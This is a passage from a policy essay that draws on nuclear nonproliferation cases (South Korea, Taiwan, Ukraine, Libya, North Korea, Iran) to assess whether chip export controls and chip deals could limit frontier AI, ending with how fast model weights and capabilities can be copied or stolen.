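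A guarantee also makes the protected state dependent on its protector, which makes the protector's threats effective. The state may forgo nuclear weapons because it feels safe or because it fears losing its protector, and it is hard to tell which from a statistical comparison of protected and unprotected states. Miller uses South Korea as evidence that threats work, while Bleek and Lorber use it as evidence that guarantees work, and the events there support both readings.

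### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971, President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from South Korea. Its president, Park Chung Hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 the American government threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and then to review its whole security relationship with South Korea. It also offered to keep protecting the country and to help with civilian nuclear energy. Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976.

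South Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before, which opened its nuclear sites to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections were useful but did not catch everything. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, though neither experiment came close to producing a weapon. Park's programme began when American protection seemed to weaken and shrank when Washington threatened to withdraw the rest, so the guarantee probably mattered both because it reassured South Korea and because South Korea could lose it.

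Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought its conventional weapons and the fuel for its power reactors largely from the United States. After inspectors and American intelligence raised suspicions, Taipei promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, and in 1977 Washington made it dismantle some of its equipment and accept visits by American experts. Two years later the United States transferred diplomatic recognition to Beijing and announced the end of its defence treaty with Taiwan.

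Taiwan resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant and deputy director of the institute responsible, fled to the United States. Washington then forced Taiwan to close its research reactor and take apart a new plutonium facility.

Macdonald notes that Taiwan may have believed the earlier American threats and continued its nuclear work anyway, either because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless or because it thought it could hide the work. Both explanations fit what happened after 1979. The United States eventually stopped the programme because it still had something to withhold and had an informant who could report what was happening inside.

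### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine could perhaps have gained control of the weapons with time and money, but it had little money and risked isolation from both Russia and the West. In exchange for the warheads, it received fuel for its power reactors, American aid and, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders and not to use force against it.

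The disarmament was easy to check. Trains took the warheads to Russia, where Ukrainian observers could follow their dismantling, and American inspectors confirmed the destruction of missiles and silos under an existing arms treaty. The last warhead left in 1996. The security promises had no comparable mechanism. The signatories agreed to consult if a dispute arose, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons.

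Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not fight, and they had never promised to. The memorandum gave Ukraine a negative guarantee from the state most likely to attack it and no positive guarantee from any other state. It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion, since Ukraine did not control them in 1994. But a government deciding today whether to give up a strategic technology can see that Ukraine gave up the warheads as agreed, could not get them back, and was then invaded by a state that had promised not to attack it.

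### Libya

A threat of sanctions works only if a state can escape them by complying. Miller develops this point in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, a 2019 commentary for the Center for a New American Security. He argues that over the previous three decades the United States had undermined its own assurances by continuing to punish states that had limited their programmes, such as Libya.

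Muammar Gaddafi's government had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Pakistani smuggling network, but was far from having a weapon. Years of sanctions had damaged Libya's oil industry. In 2003 the government negotiated secretly with Britain and the United States, which offered to end sanctions, normalise relations and provide what Miller describes as informal security assurances. The invasion of Iraq that March showed Gaddafi what might happen if he refused. The pressure grew in October, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

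American and British teams removed the most sensitive equipment within weeks, and a transport aircraft took some 25 tonnes of it to Tennessee. The IAEA checked what remained. The United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004. In 2011, while Gaddafi's forces were attacking an uprising, NATO began an air campaign that helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him in October.

NATO governments intervened because of the uprising, not because of how Libya had handled its weapons. But another ruler may see only that Gaddafi complied and that the governments which had reassured him later helped remove him. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the disarmament deal as a way to make Libya defenceless.

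### North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had a reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and inspectors had found that its declarations did not match their samples. Washington sought UN sanctions and prepared plans to bomb the site. The two countries instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, under which North Korea shut down the reactor and the nearby reprocessing plant. In return, it was promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors less suited to making weapons material, steps towards normal relations, and an assurance that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against it.

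The IAEA sealed the plants, installed cameras and kept inspectors at Yongbyon, and the freeze held for eight years. But the United States was slow to deliver what it had promised. Oil shipments often arrived late, the power reactors fell years behind, and most sanctions stayed in place until 2000. North Korea meanwhile began to enrich uranium in secret, away from Yongbyon. Miller thinks this violated the spirit of the agreement but notes that it came after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. Others see the enrichment as evidence that Pyongyang never meant to give up nuclear weapons, and the sequence of events does not settle which view is right.

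In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over its uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and separated the plutonium from 8,000 used fuel rods it had stored during the freeze. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and its sixth in 2017, as sanctions grew heavier. In 2023 it wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution.

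North Korea fits Miller's description of a state on which sanctions rarely work. It had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China kept the North Korean economy going. The Agreed Framework still delayed the country's plutonium programme, at a time when an American air strike might have started a war. The agreement's main technical weakness was that it left the fuel rods in North Korea, which needed only months to turn them into bomb material once the deal collapsed.

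### Iran

Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers had the most thorough inspections of any of these cases. Iran cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted an enrichment limit of 3.67 percent, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear sanctions, which they could restore if Iran cheated. The negotiators explicitly sought a long response window, so they chose limits under which Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, and inspectors had frequent access to the enrichment plants.

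The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Inspectors remained in the country and could report each step. They visited almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the main sites and Iran closed them to inspectors.

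A larger American and Israeli attack followed on 28 February 2026. On 18 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement, but the period ended on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

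By November the agency could no longer say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, or rule out that some had gone to a weapons programme. Its rules call for monthly checks on such material, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is believed to store the uranium. Yet the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

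Iran told the agency that it would not discuss new inspections while the United States threatened to attack again. A deputy foreign minister suspected that the agency wanted to visit the bombed sites to learn how well American weapons had worked. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, which it said could tempt inspectors to spy. Whether or not these suspicions are justified, an inspection that reassures one government can also help another choose targets. It is therefore hard for a government to admit inspectors without a promise that it won't be attacked, and it has little reason to trust that promise from a government that has attacked twice.

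The United States has continued to rely on pressure. Its treasury had sanctioned more than 1,700 Iran-related targets since February 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*, and its navy was blockading Iranian ports. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, as quoted in National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*. Iran has not decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in November its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving. The war may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years, but outsiders now know much less about the programme than they did under an agreement that Iran was keeping.

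### What carries over to AI

The lesson about dependence applies best to states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which need American chips much as Taiwan needed American reactor fuel. A threat to cut off the chips could deter these states from training frontier models, especially if Washington made it before they had spent heavily on a project. The threat will weaken if they find another supplier, or if Washington wants their money and energy too badly to carry it out, as happened when it needed Pakistan's help.

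Like the states on which sanctions usually fail, China and the United States have active programmes, large domestic economies and a strong wish to continue. Washington has already restricted chip sales to China, so its remaining leverage is partly the offer to lift those restrictions. Beijing has reason to doubt that offer because an American president left the Iran agreement while Iran was complying. None of the six cases involves a great power giving up a technology at a rival's demand.

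Although they were rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly backed a ban on nuclear weapons for other states. Coe and Vaynman argue that each feared that if one let its friends have the bomb, the other would do the same, and both would lose influence over those states without gaining an advantage. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping frontier AI from third countries, even while they compete with each other. They would find it harder to act on that interest, because a developer in either country can supply every state at once by publishing a model's weights.

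#### Counting material and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors can use the weight of a state's enriched uranium to estimate how many bombs it could make. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as the approximate amount from which a state might make a bomb. Iran's last verified stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent weighed 440.9 kilograms. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. An estimate based on the same stock would be just as good in ten years.

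Inspectors can count AI chips too, but a given number of chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Companies also buy the same chips in very large numbers for ordinary business, whereas almost no civilian user needs highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Inspectors can't remove model weights and algorithms as reliably as they can remove nuclear equipment. Libya's centrifuges went to Tennessee and Ukraine's warheads went to Russia, and neither country could get them back. A state that surrendered an AI model could keep a copy, which might make it more willing to sign, since it would be less exposed than Ukraine or Libya. But a hidden copy could also let the state resume development soon after an agreement failed, as the fuel rods at Yongbyon let North Korea do.

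#### The comparison with earlier information technologies

Some analysts, including Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence would be an information technology, which does military harm only once someone connects it to weapons or infrastructure. Arms control has relied on things outsiders can see, such as tests, quantities and use. Dumbacher therefore looks at how states have handled the internet, the radio spectrum and automation.

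Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are all subject to treaties, but international governance of radio, cyberattacks and automation has had more modest results. States share out radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865. On cyberattacks, UN expert groups have produced recommendations and confidence-building measures but no binding limits. Dumbacher finds no international agreement that restricts automation, although armies have used it since the Second World War. She expects governance of AI to be similarly weak, because AI's harms are less tangible and governments do not want to give up an advantage.

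This forecast is reasonable for finished models, which, like cyberweapons, are easy to copy and hard to see. It is less convincing for frontier training, which depends on hardware, because states have controlled computing hardware before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced goods, including computers, to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. CoCom had no treaty behind it, as Dumbacher's argument would predict, and the Soviet Union never agreed to the restrictions. It is a precedent for withholding chips from a rival, but not for a limit that both sides accept.

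Dumbacher's examples also suggest that whether something can be counted matters more than whether it is a physical weapon. She notes that the treaty banning biological weapons has limited means of enforcement. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Germs can be grown from a small sample in an ordinary laboratory, which makes them more like software than uranium. Radio agreements, by contrast, need little inspection because a state that ignores them suffers interference on its own frequencies. AI would come closer to the radio case only if governments believed that a reckless project would endanger the country running it as well as its rivals.

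## What chip export controls and chip deals have changed

The United States has withheld AI chips from China since October 2022. This is the longest-running outside attempt to hold back a state's frontier AI. It provides evidence on how well withholding chips works, but very little on whether China would accept a limit on its frontier AI in exchange for chips, because the United States has never publicly offered that exchange.

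*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave China's military modernisation as the reason for the controls and did not present them as a way to slow frontier AI. By November 2026 the Bureau also wanted to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on large numbers of chips accessed over the internet, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

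### Four years of tightening and loosening

The first rules restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, therefore sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

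In October 2023 the Bureau replaced its connection speed test with one for performance density, a chip's arithmetic speed relative to its area. The new test brought the H800 under the controls. The Bureau also began to require licences for exports to 43 countries to stop resale to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among them, so the Gulf states first became subject to these controls as suspected transit points. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at high speed.

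Nvidia next designed the H20 for China. It has much less arithmetic speed but plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. According to Pillsbury (2026), Trump announced in December that China could buy the far more capable H200 in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips.

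The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and that it ships no more than half as many chips to China as it sells for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment. None of these conditions limits the size or ability of the models a buyer trains.

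By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips of this class for companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000. Since an H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, those chips alone could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about three weeks.

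Few H200 chips reached China at first. As of May, Nvidia had delivered none because the approved companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In July an American official still described H200 exports as minimal. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but announced in November, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping them, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

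The same article cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or one of the figures is wrong.

#### Buying and renting abroad

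Some Chinese companies also got chips without importing them into China. They bought through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia until the Bureau announced on 31 May 2026 that it would enforce licensing there too. The Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips* attributes the loophole to a decision in May 2025 not to enforce an earlier rule. The Bureau replied that the requirement had been in place since 2023, and Nvidia said it had already been unable to make such sales. It is therefore unclear how many sellers thought the requirement had lapsed.

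Others rented computing power in foreign data centres, a practice addressed by a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At the usual 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier project. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

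The Bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Enforcement depends largely on the sellers. They must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and must not go ahead with a sale if the data centre does not supply enough information, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers customers who rent through an intermediary, but sellers may be unable to identify them.

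Observers on both sides attributed the timing to American politics. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote on X that a scandal at Nvidia had prompted the rule. In the Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. If they are right, Beijing could have done little to avoid the rule, which is the weakness Miller saw in American sanctions on Libya.

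### How many chips get round the controls

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to guess from known cases how many others stayed hidden. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025. That figure is a minimum because it excludes deals the reporters did not find.

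The only estimate of chip purchases through foreign subsidiaries is one industry source's guess that they ran to hundreds of thousands, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026). The article suggests that such purchases could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But American cloud companies were building large data centres there at the same time, and their orders would appear in the same statistics.

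Smuggled chips may matter less to China than rented computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). On those figures, cutting off the rentals would remove more than four times as much computing power as ending all smuggling. The article does not explain how the forecast was made, and the forecast describes behaviour under the old rules. Companies that can no longer rent may turn to smugglers, which is one reason for the interest in chips that report their own location.

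### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Chinese developers have said repeatedly that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation. Developers who are behind have a motive to blame a chip shortage, but these statements are more believable because they contradict the official Chinese position that the controls will not hold back the country's AI.

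Investors also seemed to expect the November rule to hurt Chinese companies that train models and help those that make chips. The Business Times reports that the day after Washington announced it, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 percent, while those of Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent. One day of trading is evidence only of expectations, but it separates these two effects, which the rest of the record mixes together.

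Despite the chip shortage, Chinese models have stayed close to American ones in capability, partly because their developers can learn from published weights and through distillation. The shortage may have limited how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve more than it has limited the quality of their best models.

Huawei and other Chinese companies have meanwhile built their own AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had reason to give a low figure, since a high one would have suggested that his controls were failing. Even twice that number would have been less than half the number of H200-class chips that the Bureau had approved by May 2026.

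China's main obstacle is chipmaking equipment. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a paper for an Austrian institute, describes several ways China is trying to overcome it. Chinese factories combine older lithography machines to get results close to those of newer ones. This is less reliable and more expensive, but the state can cover the extra cost. Since late 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers also built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though in June 2026 it was unclear whether the machine fully worked.

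#### Why cause is hard to establish

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because we cannot observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing the years before and after the controls began in October 2022 does not help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later. Demand for AI chips then rose worldwide, and Chinese companies would probably have spent far more on chips of their own even without the controls. Beijing was also pursuing self-reliance before the controls, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic chips.

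Other countries are a poor guide to how China would have done without export controls. Most of Western Europe could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period and still produced fewer leading models than China, so access to chips is clearly not enough to produce such models. But Europe differs from China in investment, the size of its technology companies and how much it wants to compete, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of chips.

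The United States has repeatedly stopped and restarted sales of particular chips, but the effect of these changes is hard to isolate because the Chinese government told its companies to avoid the H200 or held the chips at the border. A low number of H200s in China is therefore partly the result of Chinese policy. The large number of licence applications shows that sellers expected strong demand, but it may overstate what buyers wanted, since companies that expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

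### Beijing's countermeasures

China has also shown that it can apply economic pressure. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. Ten days later China's commerce ministry announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking. The ministry presented them partly as a response to the American move, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). Späth puts China's share of the world's rare earth refining and processing capacity at about 90 percent, so even ore mined elsewhere mostly passes through Chinese plants.

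The ministry borrowed its methods from Washington. It claimed authority over foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It also required a licence for rare earths used to develop or make logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions*. American rules define the chipmaking they restrict in a similar way.

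Trump and Xi agreed to a truce at the end of October. China suspended its new controls, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries until November 2026, with an extension left open (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In this case pressure did make the American government change course. The Business Times described a tacit bargain that followed, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals.

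The rule on renting strained that bargain. Two days before the rule took effect, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could retaliate without announcing anything new, by letting its suspension of the rare-earth controls lapse on 10 January 2027. Its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States lasts until November 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* (2026).

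### A plan to ration chips worldwide

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have used access to chips as leverage over almost every country. It offered the most advanced American models, and the large groups of chips needed to train them, to places willing to accept security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also introduced the first export controls on the unpublished weights of the most powerful closed models.

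The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies kept nearly unrestricted access, and China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes got none. Each country in between, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and Israel, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total by the end of 2027. A government that aligned its export controls with Washington's could double that amount, and data centres that met strict security standards could obtain more.

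Fifty thousand H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap would therefore have let a middle-tier country train a model above California's threshold, but not keep pace with companies that were buying hundreds of thousands of chips. It would have slowed such countries without requiring them to make any commitments about their models. They could have earned more chips by improving their security, so a fully compliant country could have moved closer to the frontier.

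One advantage of the rule over later deals was that every government could see beforehand what it would gain or lose. Miller found that sanctions deter best when states can foresee them, but nobody found out whether the same holds for chips. Industry and several partner countries protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The Bureau formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

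### Chip deals in the Gulf

The Emirati company G42 had worked with Huawei, and by late 2023 it needed American licences for the chips it wanted. In 2024 it agreed to use American rather than Chinese technology as part of a deal with Microsoft, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The American and Emirati governments then made their own agreements, which Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) summarises and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out. Saudi Arabia obtained chips for Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund.

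| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | A $1.5 billion investment | G42 uses American instead of Chinese technology |
| US framework with the Emirates, May 2025 | Access to advanced chips and servers | The Emirates invest a matching amount in American AI infrastructure |
| American approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or their equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
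| American rule on the Emirates, July 2026 | Chips without a licence for the government, two Emirati companies and eight American ones | The two Emirati companies become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again |

The published conditions cover who supplies the equipment, who owns the companies, who may use the chips and whether the chips could end up in China. None of them limits frontier development. The eight American companies on the Emirati list of approved users include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The arrangement may therefore give frontier developers more places to train. The list also does not prevent G42 from training larger models of its own.

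The G42 deal is nevertheless the best evidence that an inducement can change the behaviour of a courted state. The demand was specific, and the company could meet it immediately. Compliance was fairly easy to check because Microsoft was working inside G42's data centres and Huawei equipment is visible. A limit on the size of training runs would be less visible and would require the recipient to give up more, so we cannot conclude that G42 would have accepted one.

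Washington enforces the later arrangements mostly by controlling future supply. Companies not on the Emirati list still need a licence, and the two Emirati companies must apply again if they miss the ownership deadline. The Bureau keeps an export control officer in the country. Since November 2026, sellers also need a licence if an Emirati data centre will rent Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power. An American programme announced in 2024 went further by letting data centres qualify for chips if they accepted on-site inspections and limits on quantity. The Bureau abolished it along with the Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

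The United States cannot easily take back chips it has delivered, and they keep working for years. But data centres need new generations of chips to stay competitive, so the supplier regains some leverage with each upgrade. Washington may be reluctant to use that leverage against the Emirates. The July rule cites their help in the American military campaign against Iran and more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States, and punishing the Emirates would put these ties at risk. Washington had the same difficulty with Pakistan.

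### How courted states respond

Other states have tried to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them technological swing states, countries with real technical abilities and close ties to both powers that cannot impose rules on others. Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that each has turned its position into influence. Since outsiders cannot fully inspect AI systems or verify what the great powers claim about them, both powers can use countries that offer trusted audits, standards or mediation.

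South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Tran compares these waivers to financial options, because they gave the companies time to see how the rivalry developed before committing billions. Seoul is also paying for Korean foundation models, which would leave it less exposed to either power. Washington could end the waivers at any time, and at the end of 2025 it replaced them with approvals that must be renewed every year.

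Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment, cooperating with the United States, China and the European Union on separate tasks without joining any bloc. It offers certification schemes and audits that companies from all sides can use. Tran expects this to make Singapore harder to coerce than South Korea, because software and standards are easier to change than factories. The rule of November 2026 counts against that expectation. Despite its good standing in AI governance, Singapore now needs American licences for advanced chips because of the risk of resale, after Washington suspected that chips were reaching China.

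India acts as a mediator. It belongs to American-led technology partnerships and also claims to speak for poorer countries. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion. Tran argues that such framing affects what other governments see as legitimate. If so, India would be reluctant to support a limit on frontier AI that looked like a way to keep poorer countries behind.

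Tran covers only three countries and does not claim to prove that their strategies caused the outcomes, or examine whether any of them would give up frontier development. The study does show that such states value keeping several suppliers and partners. If an offer of chips requires them to break with China, accepting it therefore means losing a partner they value as well as paying for the chips. A limit that both the United States and China supported would not force them to choose between the two.

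#### China's offers

China's main offer to these states is software without political conditions. Its developers release open-weight models, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and keep it from being limited to a few states and companies. The proposal promised members help with building AI capacity without requiring them to limit development in return.

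Hardware is the weak part of China's offer, since Huawei can hardly meet demand at home. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia had more to lose from offending Washington than it could gain from so few chips. If Chinese production grows, states that both countries are courting will be able to refuse American conditions more easily, and American threats to cut off their chip supply will deter them less.

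### Time gained and leverage spent

Supporters of the controls argue that they have gained time. Chinese developers had to smuggle chips, rent them or make do with weaker ones, which took money and effort, and their own complaints suggest that this hurt them. Domestic chips have not yet filled the gap. Supporters see the loopholes and the loosening of the controls as the main mistakes. When Trump allowed exports of the H200 to China, Democrats in Congress objected that the chip would help China's army and economy, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

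Critics reply that the controls gave China's government and companies a common interest in replacing American chips. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had little reason to buy from Huawei if Nvidia's chips were better. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some American officials came to share this concern and hoped that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips would slow the search for substitutes. Beijing's response suggests that the offer came late. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the government restricted imports to protect domestic suppliers and reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States first.

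Both readings can be true, because a shortage can slow developers for several years and still leave them with their own suppliers at the end. The evidence for delay is stronger so far, since it includes developers' own statements about what they lack today. The case for lost leverage depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

The United States did not ask China to limit its AI models in return for either of two concessions on chip controls. It allowed sales of the H200 to China for a 25 percent fee, and it refrained from adding restrictions in order to maintain its supply of minerals. In an agreement to slow AI, it could still offer Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which it has never allowed China to buy. But chips have a drawback as a reward for restraint, because a state that later broke the agreement would have more computing power for developing AI.

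## How fast frontier capabilities are copied

Withholding chips makes it harder for a state to build a frontier model, but the state can still copy one, or some of its capabilities. It can steal the weights of a rival's model, download them if the developer has published them, or train its own model on the rival model's answers. It can also learn the algorithms from papers, former employees or its own experiments, and repeat the work for less than the first developer spent. The speed of copying affects how long a leader that stops development will stay ahead, and how many states an agreement would eventually have to include.

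### Theft of model weights

The one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so a line that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second transmits it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. The thief then has a complete model, but the owner still has the original, so checking the owner's weights would not reveal the theft. Finding one stolen copy also does not show that there are no others. By contrast, if someone stole 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the next inspection would show the loss, and police could undo the theft by recovering the metal.

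Developers can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does not help against an employee who carries the file out on a drive. A 2024 RAND study identified dozens of attack methods, from tricking staff to a military takeover, and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

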